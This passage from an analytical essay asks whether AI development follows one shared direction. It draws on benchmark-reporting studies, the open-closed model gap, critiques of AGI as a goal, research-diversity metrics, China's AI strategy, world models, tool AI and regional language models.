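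Epoch AI gives an older example of how uneven AI capabilities can be. People completed about 73% of a set of simple computer tasks, which took them a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. Yet AI could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

Uneven growth makes it hard to give AI progress a single speed, because the speed depends on the field. It is less of a problem for the claim that AI follows a single path. In the notation of the first section, the coordinates of *x*(*t*) can grow at different rates and still trace one curve, as long as every developer's systems improve in the same uneven way. Tesla's slower progress could mean that driving is hard for any AI, or that Tesla is on a different path because it builds a different kind of system. Telling these apart would require results from several developers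 using different methods on the same task.

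## Whose tests define the frontier

Whoever chooses the tests behind a capability index helps decide which systems count as the frontier. If no popular test covers a developer's work, that developer will seem to make no progress. Developers' choices about what to measure, pursue and publish are also evidence for or against the claim that they share a direction.

### What 11 developers chose to report

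*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Seven are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers chose these developers for their results on a public chatbot leaderboard and their place in Stanford's list of notable models. Developers with unusual aims are less likely to appear on such lists, so the sample probably overstates how much developers in general have in common.

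The researchers searched press releases and company blog posts by hand and recorded all 231 benchmarks they found. They sorted these by what each benchmark's authors claim it measures, using 22 categories such as mathematics, factual accuracy and the use of software tools, and a benchmark could go into more than one. A single researcher did the sorting and the others reviewed it, so nobody knows how often independent coders would have agreed.

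Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) had results from only one developer, and just 17 had results from six or more. The 63.2% figure is not strong evidence against a shared direction, because it gives a test that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared everywhere. If each of the 11 developers reported the same ten tests and two of its own, 22 of the 32 tests (69%) would have results from only one developer, even though ten of the twelve tests in every announcement would be the same.

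Real announcements have fewer benchmarks in common than those in this example. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025 (problems from an American mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils), appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time, and for the tenth most common benchmark the figure is 6%. Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements allow very little comparison between models. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis avoid this problem by running the same tests on every model, but they still have to choose the tests. Epoch AI looks for widely used ones, so developers' choices of benchmarks influence its index too.

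Some tests are equally popular with Western and Chinese developers, while others are popular mainly with one group.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Popularity rank, Western developers | Popularity rank, Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 5 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 6 | 1 |
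| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 30 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in several languages | 8 | 45 |

Mathematics and software repair rank the same in both groups. The largest differences are in images and languages. These may reflect different products more than different aims, since developers don't report image tests for text-only models.

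### From mathematics to agents

The researchers classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics, six as testing reasoning and knowledge, and three as testing programming. The mathematics count is overstated because it includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions are all on chemistry, physics or biology. Still, the top 15 include no test of writing style or health advice.

About three-quarters of the announcements cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. In these tests, 42% of the questions are about science and engineering, 19% about the humanities and social sciences, and 7% about law, so a high score for "general" knowledge depends heavily on science and engineering.

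Over the course of 2025, tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning appeared in a smaller share of announcements, while agentic tests became more common. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning (working out and carrying out the steps towards a goal) date from that year.

Developers also disagreed about what a given test measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A chart that sorted results by the developers' labels would show results from the same test as progress in different abilities.

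Company employees make up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and academics 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures are 49.3% and 33.0%. One year of announcements is weak evidence for the shift towards industry that Baack and colleagues see, because a company can cite its own test the day it publishes it, while an outsider's test takes time to be adopted. The newest benchmarks would therefore have a larger share of industry authors in any year. There is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest, since developers reported results on 36 benchmarks that they had written, alone or with others.

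None of the 231 benchmarks tests for social bias or for resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an AI system reads). Developers usually report such results in model cards, technical documents that the study left out. The announcements are therefore better evidence of what companies want customers to notice than of what the companies work on.

### Why the gap between open and closed models keeps changing

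The gap between developers can change when they change what they measure, even if nobody speeds up or slows down. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, applies this to open-weight models and their closed rivals, whose parameters are private. People usually measure the gap with a single number, most often the Artificial Analysis index, which combines about ten tests. Lambert argues that this number depends on which tasks the industry currently counts as the frontier, and that the industry's focus shifts every 12 to 18 months.

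After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, developers concentrated on conversation, mathematics and simple programs. Models soon became good at conversation, and mathematics later became less central. During 2025 developers shifted their focus to complex programming and other agentic work, including terminal tasks, in which an AI system operates a computer through typed commands. By April 2026, when Lambert was writing, the leading closed developers were spending huge sums on these tasks and had started on accounting, law and healthcare.

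Each kind of task needs its own training material, much of which now consists of environments, simulated settings in which a model practises a task and software scores the result. In Lambert's account, a few leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and the companies close behind them, often Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. The followers can therefore catch up on established tasks while the leaders move on to new ones. He expects open models to have more trouble in fields like law and healthcare, where far less data is public than in programming, but he admits that the evidence is very limited.

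In a made-up example, a 20-point gap opens whenever the leaders take up a new kind of task, and the followers then close it by one point a month. If an index switches to the newest task every 15 months, the measured gap will shrink from 20 points to 5 and then jump back to 20, even though the followers catch up at the same rate throughout. Something similar may explain part of the wider gap between American and Chinese models that Tom's Hardware reported in autumn 2026, after Artificial Analysis added new benchmarks.

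Lambert's account supports a shared direction, but not a fixed one. In the first section's notation, the curve bends, and the followers take the same bends a little later. He thinks the cause is commercial. Many companies would switch to a much cheaper open model that did their work equally well, so OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep finding valuable tasks at which their models are clearly better. If he is right, customers with different needs could have led development in another direction. His evidence is mostly his own observation of the industry, though the growth of agentic tests in the 2025 announcements fits his account.

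### AGI as the field's goal

The popular benchmarks MMMU and MMLU-Pro are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a level in a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. An AI system reaches this level if it performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Baack and colleagues object that the framework leaves open how many tasks would be enough and how to determine the 90th percentile.

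In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports, the company agreed with Microsoft on a definition that requires at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

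They also think a vague goal makes for weak science, because researchers can present almost any high score as a step towards AGI when no result would count against that claim. They list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from handling many kinds of task to coping with unfamiliar data. Promising generality lets people put off deciding which tasks matter, a decision that involves social values as well as engineering. The cost of computing also keeps most universities, and most of the people AGI would supposedly serve, from having much influence on the goal.

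Another of their objections extends Hooker's hardware lottery from methods to goals. In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt an aim because of incentives or luck, without good scientific or social reasons. One of their examples is chasing the top score on a popular benchmark. They recommend pursuing many specific goals through many approaches, dividing computing power more evenly among them, and involving more people in choosing them.

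Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against the response that AGI only needs a better definition. They say that people value AGI because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it. They concede that someone may find a way to pursue AGI without these problems. If the field must have a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI and would need just as much work to define.

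If AGI has no agreed meaning, laboratories that pursue it may have different goals, which would weaken the single-trajectory claim. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that AI research has become too uniform, which suggests that the laboratories are doing much the same thing. Both can be true if developers build similar systems with different goals in mind. In that case, redefining AGI would do little to redirect development unless tests, budgets or customers changed as well.

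A defender of the present course can reply that users want general capability and developers compete to provide it, even if philosophers dispute the term. A customer who can get writing, translation and programming from one model doesn't have to buy three. The popularity of the general-knowledge tests supports this reply, as does Lambert's point that revenue depends on an edge in performance. But Lambert also notes that Google's Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark results and hardly mattered for agents, which were then the most important commercial use. Buyers seem to reward particular abilities, and "general capability" partly means whichever ones are selling. The reply also doesn't address whether general capability is a good goal, because a goal that wins through commercial incentives is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mean by a goal lottery.

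*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes specialised systems as the target instead, and argues that concentrating on one kind of language model slows progress by narrowing the search. It adds that these models' errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that models never correct their mistakes. METR's time horizons have lengthened from minutes to many hours, so models must have become more accurate or better at recovering from mistakes. The argument for varied research doesn't depend on this weakness.

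### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for a loss of variety in preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and the researchers kept more than 550 of them. They measured how evenly papers were distributed over the topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of both called the Rao–Stirling index:

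D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of papers on topic *i*, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different topics.

Evenness and the combined index both rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and then stagnated from 2017. Papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure and were cited about twice as often on average. Companies favoured language, vision, recommendation systems and advertising, while academics did relatively more work on health and on legal and ethical questions.

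The difference between companies and universities is uncertain. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was usually narrower, but in 13 of the 18 versions of the calculation the difference was too small to distinguish from chance at the 5% level. Stanford, MIT and other elite American universities were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft, although these estimates are imprecise.

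An index based on shares can also fall when researchers haven't abandoned any topic. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, split equally between two methods at a distance of 1. The index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the field then grows to 10,000 papers, with 1,000 on the less popular method, the index drops to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, even though the number of papers on that method has doubled. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Large language models rose from almost nothing to the leading topic by 2025, while older subjects such as optimisation lost share but kept a large number of papers.

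Newer measurements mostly point towards concentration but differ on when it started. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) tracks inequality among 150 topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every topic has the same share and approaches 1 when a single topic has everything. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then began to rise, at a time when the diversity measured by Klinger and colleagues was growing. The two studies use different papers and topics, which may explain the conflict. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of pairs of papers and finds an almost linear decline in diversity across computer science. The decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that the topics of three leading machine-learning conferences have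 also converged.

Together, these studies make it likely that researchers increasingly work on the same kind of system. This doesn't show that they share a direction, because one group may study language models to make them cheaper and another to make them easier to understand.

### Who can afford to set the agenda

Companies gained influence over the agenda as AI research became more expensive. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson on industry's growing control of computing power, data and skilled researchers. The share of papers with a company co-author at leading AI conferences rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies working alone or with universities held the best result 62% of the time before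 2017 and 91% from 2020.

Funding statements give a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies remained the main funders. The two measures are compatible because a company's own employees can write a paper without declaring a grant. The fall after 2020 may only reflect companies moving away from conference papers.

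Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that industry accounts for over 90% of notable models and that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold training code, parameter counts and dataset sizes. Published papers therefore cover less and less of the work at the frontier, and counting their topics can't show whether companies' private research is equally narrow. Industry's dominance doesn't by itself prove that AI development follows a single direction, because companies with the same resources could use them for different things.

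### National rankings

Rankings of countries by AI "readiness" or "capacity" have the same problem in a cruder form. In 2023 Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, criticised several of them. The consultancy Oxford Insights gave equal weight to ten indicators, so having a national AI strategy counted as much as the rate of internet use. Seven of the ten came from other indexes. Some rankings counted AI services regardless of how advanced they were, so a large search engine could count the same as a city council using decades-old software. Others relied on the skills LinkedIn users listed for themselves, although LinkedIn is more popular in some countries than in others.

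Chatham House would give more attention to institutions, including a free press, the rule of law and economic equality, because these affect whether AI serves the public. An index built that way would reflect its makers' priorities just as much, and it would probably rank countries differently. Many governments have made a higher rank a policy goal, which gives them a reason to invest in whatever the index measures, much as developers have a reason to train for popular tests. Countries may grow more alike because they all follow the same ranking.

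Even the best-known comparison, between the United States and China, depends on what is measured. In its summary of the 2026 AI Index, United Nations University describes research and development as "less like a single race and more like two different ones". China leads in publications, citations and patents, and its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers grew from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the strongest models are still mostly American. But papers and models are stages of the same work. A method published by a Chinese laboratory can be used in an American model within months, so the fact that each country leads on different measures is poor evidence that they are developing AI in different directions.

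## Developers that aim at something else

A developer that says it wants something else and then builds it would be better evidence for a separate direction. China is the usual example. In March 2026 Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, argued in *China is running multiple AI races* that American companies are racing towards AGI while Chinese ones compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. He calls the Chinese approach "a fundamentally different bet on how AI will shape the future".

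### Efficiency, adoption and physical integration

The four largest American cloud companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 when Chan wrote. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, and they have found several ways to get more out of each one. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which is split into many parts and uses only the most relevant ones for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, one of Alibaba's Qwen models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token, or 9%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion out of a trillion, about 3%. Another is quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each and 500 at 4 bits.

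The savings show up in prices. In January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens, about a quarter of GPT-5.2's $4.81. Chan concedes that distillation from American models may explain part of the performance, but he doesn't think it explains all of it.

A developer's focus on efficiency is weak evidence that it is heading in a separate direction, because it can use the savings to build either a cheaper model or a more capable one. Forecasters who measure progress in effective compute would place a laboratory that halves the computing needed for a result on the same path as one that doubles its chips.

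Two countries could adopt the same kind of AI to different extents, so a lead in adoption wouldn't show that a country is developing different capabilities. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, and their developers try to earn money from services built around them. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. But the figures collected in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* show that it isn't clear whether China leads in adoption.

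| Source or year | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use in organisations | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| 2024 | Factory robots in operation | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

Physical integration is the best candidate for a different direction, because tests of language and mathematics don't cover the ability to control a car or a robot's hand. Chan points to Chinese robotaxi companies expanding abroad, firms such as Unitree and AgiBot racing to build thousands of humanoid robots, and a ByteDance phone whose assistant operates apps by itself. This difference is also partly one of degree. Chan notes that Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in autonomous driving,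 and an assistant that operates apps needs much the same skills as the agents American laboratories are training.

### What Beijing asks for

The main statement of the Chinese government's aims is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It asks officials to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation, with examples that range from farm machinery to elder care. By 2027 the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%, and by 2030 it should exceed 90%. (Some Western accounts describe these as targets for integrating AI into the six fields, which is a much vaguer thing to measure.)

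The policy also includes goals familiar to American laboratories. The State Council wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, more efficient training, and research into several technical paths and new model architectures. A later manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets a goal of three to five general-purpose large models deeply applied in industry, together with specialised models for every sector. Beijing therefore wants both widespread use and general models.

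American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* makes the strongest case for taking China's aims on their own terms. Americans judge the contest by benchmarks, the size of data centres and the time left until AGI. They rarely ask how the United States does in the categories China emphasises, such as factory robots, where it is far behind. The essay suggests that Beijing's focus on applications may be a sincere judgement about where the benefits of AI will arise, rather than a consolation for failing to reach the frontier.

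The same American Affairs essay finds that Beijing has not settled on one approach, which weakens any simple contrast between two national directions. It describes three schools of thought in China. Some people expect to reach AGI by scaling up language models. Advocates of embodied AI think it will come from robots and cars that learn from the physical world. Others treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose value goes mainly to those who find uses for it. Local governments also have their own priorities. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for releasing an open model, and five times that for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

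Translation can also make aims look more alike than they are. Luong points out that official Chinese documents use the term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI with broad abilities, without comparing it to human intelligence. Officials connect it with development goals such as higher factory productivity. A Chinese policy translated as promoting "AGI" may therefore promote something OpenAI would not call AGI.

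Analysts disagree about how far the state chose the open-weight approach. Luong sees it as a strategy that Beijing designed and supports. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, attributes it to commercial rivalry: Alibaba released Qwen to sell cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao chatbot closed. Both can be partly right, since a government can reward a practice that companies adopted for their own reasons.

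Graylin also uses a game, the stag hunt, in which players choose what to pursue, unlike in the race models described earlier. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In Graylin's comparison, the United States is going after the stag alone by pursuing superintelligence, while China is catching hares by pursuing practical uses. His conclusion assumes that neither country can build superintelligence without the other's help. If one could, pursuing it alone might bring large benefits, and the game would no longer support his advice.

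### Chinese developers who want AGI

Chan names two exceptions to his account, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Liang described AGI as his team's next hard problem in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from the year he founded DeepSeek. By 2026 he was promising investors that the company would keep releasing open models while pursuing AGI, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Wu told a conference in 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. American Affairs adds the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai), who both say they want to reach AGI by scaling language models.

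These four companies produce many of China's best-known models, so the exceptions make up a large part of the field. They also advertise those models largely by citing scores on the same mathematics and programming tests as their American rivals.

The most detailed evidence about any of them comes from minutes and a recording of a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, notes that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. In Momentum Works' translation, Liang says DeepSeek builds each model primarily for its own use, so that it can develop the next one faster. He would put a general agent and coding before finance and medicine. He sees no limit to scaling language models. In the minutes, video generation and world models (systems that simulate an environment to predict what happens next)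 are peripheral, and embodied AI comes last.

If the record is genuine, DeepSeek's plan closely resembles that of the leading American laboratories, including the use of AI to speed up AI research. Developments at the frontier also seem to affect its decisions. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted its $7.4 billion fundraising.

### Preference or necessity

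Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects preference or adaptation to scarce chips, while Chan thinks necessity is part of the explanation. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, add weak demand as a third cause. Chinese firms often build their own software instead of buying it, and the domestic software market is about a quarter the size of the American one. So even a developer with plenty of chips might have to sell at low prices or abroad.

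A developer's choices show whether it wants to build AGI only when it has enough computing for a frontier training run. Suppose that a run requires 30 units of computing and a developer has 10. It will not attempt the run, whether or not it wants to build AGI. With more than 30 units, it could either attempt the run or do something else.

| Explanation | What the developer would do with much more computing |
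|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Train much larger models and give efficiency less priority |
| Weak demand | Train larger models if it can sell their use abroad, and keep prices low at home |
| Preference | Spend most of it on serving users and on cheap or specialised models |

DeepSeek is the closest thing to a test so far. According to the minutes Zhang describes, it has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Liang says that the largest models use roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions for China's most advanced, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even with all its new money. In terms of the example, DeepSeek is still below 30 units. But Liang attributes every difference from the American laboratories to computing, and wants to cut DeepSeek's lag from 12–18 months to 3–6. He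 says that American companies never developed the Chinese skill at keeping costs down because they didn't have to. He comes close to admitting that the differences are due to necessity, though he was asking investors for money and so had a reason to say he lacked it.

DeepSeek's use of new Chinese chips fits this reading but doesn't prove it. In November 2026 a Russian technology site reported, in *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend*, that the company plans to train its next large model, V5, from the start on Huawei's Ascend 950. It had previously used Chinese chips mainly to run finished models. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips* describes Ascend chips already handling large-scale user traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. DeepSeek may have used the chips to run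 models first because running a model is easier than training one, so new chips are ready for it sooner. That explanation is simpler than concluding that DeepSeek cares more about users than about training.

The Chinese government's behaviour, by contrast, suggests that reaching the frontier quickly is not its overriding aim. After the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect Chinese chipmakers, as Chan notes. If speed had mattered most, the government would have let its laboratories buy all they could. This is good evidence that it prefers self-reliance, though self-reliance could itself be preparation for a longer race. Most likely, the leading Chinese laboratories want what their American rivals want and economise because they must, while the government also values adoption, manufacturing and independence for their own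 sake.

Developers can continue in a direction they first took out of necessity, even after the necessity has passed. Luong describes two feedback loops. In the first, developers build on one another's open models, so each release helps the next. In the second, factories that use AI produce data that can't be collected from the internet, which improves industrial models and leads more factories to use them. The second loop resembles Arthur's adoption model, with data in place of know-how and spare parts. If it is strong, Chinese developers might keep working on industrial AI even after chips become plentiful.

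The evidence for the second loop is still modest. In Luong's example, AI quality inspection at a factory in Guangdong cut repair rates by 20% and saved a little over 1 million yuan a year. These results show that the system was useful, but not that its data improved later models elsewhere. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained fragmented.

### LeCun and world models

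The clearest disagreement about technical direction is within countries rather than between them. Liang considers world models peripheral, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers them the main route to human-level intelligence and thinks language models are a dead end. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

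LeCun's objection is that a system trained to predict the next token learns little about how the physical world works. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what happens next. An encoder *E* turns the present scene *x* and the later scene *y* into lists of numbers, and a predictor *P* tries to get from one to the other, given an action *a*. Training reduces the distance

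‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

Training can easily reduce the distance to zero by making *E* give the same output for every scene, but then the system has learned nothing. Researchers guard against this in several ways, for instance by computing E(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Once the system works, a robot can use it to plan by simulating many possible actions and picking those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

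V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is an example of progress by this measure. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Without further training, it controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and it moved unfamiliar objects to the right place in 65 to 80% of attempts. That success rate is impressive for so little robot data, but far below what a factory would need.

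The robot system would have no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since most of the index's benchmarks require written answers. It would be missing from the chart, so a reader would not see that another approach existed. The researchers attached a language model to V-JEPA 2 so that it could answer questions about videos. The combined system could take some ordinary tests of video understanding, but its score would depend partly on the kind of model LeCun hopes to replace.

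### Tool AI and the shape of proteins

World models are another route to general intelligence, but people who favour "Tool AI" question that goal. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in 2012 with the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to a person. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute developed the idea into a policy proposal in 2025. He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to prevent that combination. Under his proposal, systems with only one or two of these qualities could keep improving, with lighter rules where the risk is lower.

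AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the standard example of such a tool. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists otherwise have to find the shape through slow, expensive experiments. Researchers test such programs in a contest held every two years, using proteins whose shapes are not yet public. The score, called GDT, is the average of the percentages of the protein that the program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

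The second version of AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to experimental results. For the hardest class of proteins, the best median score rose from just under 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. DeepMind has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. It also developed GraphCast (2023), which produced a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single machine and beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

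A capability index would not cover either system, for the same reason that it does not cover V-JEPA 2. The problem would be worse for a more general tool. If a developer deliberately kept a good language model from acting on its own, the model would lose points on every agentic test, and the index would count a safety feature as a loss of ability.

The best-known objection comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2016 that tools tend to turn into agents, because a system that can act on its conclusions and choose what to learn next is worth more than one that waits for a person. The growth of coding agents since then supports him, as does Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, which uses the company's general Gemini models to propose hypotheses and research plans. But AlphaFold is useful without being autonomous, so the pressure to build agents is probably much weaker for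 tasks with a well-defined input and answer. Google DeepMind builds both Gemini and AlphaFold, which shows that a single developer can pursue several directions, with very different budgets.

### Models for other languages

Developers of models for smaller languages usually aim only for a system that works well and cheaply for people the leading models serve badly. The leading models are also more expensive to use in poorly represented languages, because providers charge by the token and the models split text in those languages into more tokens. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Burmese, the Burmese speaker pays three times as much for the same content. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the difference could be as large as fifteenfold.

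AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds the SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia. It measures progress with its own set of tests, SEA-HELM, which covers knowledge of local culture and languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Vietnamese. In late 2025 AI Singapore reported that its newest model ranked first on these tests among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, and that it could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. A general index would place the model well below the frontier, since most of the index's benchmarks are in English and its scores do not reflect whether a model can run on a laptop.

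AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. It then switched to adapting models by Meta and Google, and the version that scored highest on its tests is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. It kept its aim but stopped training its own base models, presumably because starting from a model trained with far more computing gave better results, even in Thai.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre took the opposite course with Apertus (2025), training it from scratch on text that was about 40% non-English. They wanted a model whose training data, code and parameters were all open to inspection. They left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if the owners objected after the text had been collected, and they changed the training method so that the model would rarely recite passages word for word. They could not have achieved these aims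 by adapting Qwen, because outsiders do not know everything that went into training Qwen. An index would place Apertus some way behind the leading models and would not measure what its developers were trying to improve.

### Branches of one path

The strongest reply to all these cases is that developers with different aims still build on the same general models. SEA-LION is one example, and robotics has others. Luong describes how the Shanghai AI Lab adapted a small version of Qwen to build InternVLA-M1, a robot-control model. More than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Qwen, many of them small and made for one task. Beijing's manufacturing plan also includes a few general models alongside the specialised ones. On this view, general models are the main line of AI development, and developers that aim at something else depend on it.

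How much a branch depends on the trunk can be written as a simple sum. Let *B* be the ability of the base model, *β* the share of its improvement that carries over to the special task, and *L* what the specialist adds:

N = βB + L

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* rises by 10 points a year and *L* by 2. If *β* is 0.8, the specialist's system improves by 10 points a year, 8 of which come from the trunk. If *β* is 0.1, it improves by 3, and only 1 comes from the trunk. A specialist could estimate *β* by giving an old and a new base model the same extra training and comparing the results. AI Singapore has changed its base model repeatedly, which suggests that *β* is high for languages. It may be much lower for the precise control of a robot's hand, since text contains little information about grip.

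AlphaFold, GraphCast and V-JEPA 2's robot controller are not built on a general language model, so the reply has to rest on shared methods and equipment. AlphaFold uses a version of the attention mechanism found in language models, and all three run on chips designed for neural networks. In Dosi's terms they belong to the same paradigm. But technologies within a paradigm can develop in several directions, so protein prediction and coding agents need not follow the same path.

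To the extent that the reply is right, it supports the carry-along claim more than the pace-only claim. If most specialised systems are built from a few general models, slowing the development of those models would slow the rest. But governments, companies and researchers would still choose which specialised systems to develop, and different choices would produce different capabilities. The reply therefore doesn't support the strong version of the pace-only claim, that people can change only the speed of AI development.

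The branches are small when measured by funding. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion, while Chan cites $650 billion for four American companies in 2026. A single path is a fair description of where most of the spending goes, but a poorer guide to what is possible, because AlphaFold transformed its field at a small fraction of the cost of today's largest language models.

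## How one developer's advance or pause reaches the others

Most AI spending goes into general models, and the companies that build them learn much from one another. The carry-along claim is that when one developer advances, the others advance too, and that when it stops, they slow. These two parts need separate evidence, because a developer could benefit from another's progress and still keep advancing after the other stops. How much it slowed would probably depend on how much of the work it was already doing itself.

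### How know-how spreads

Publication is the most open channel. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), points out that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake Google. Papers now reveal less because leading companies have become more secretive.

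Open weights give rivals the finished model, which a paper can't do. The United States and China have both gained from this. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and after R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

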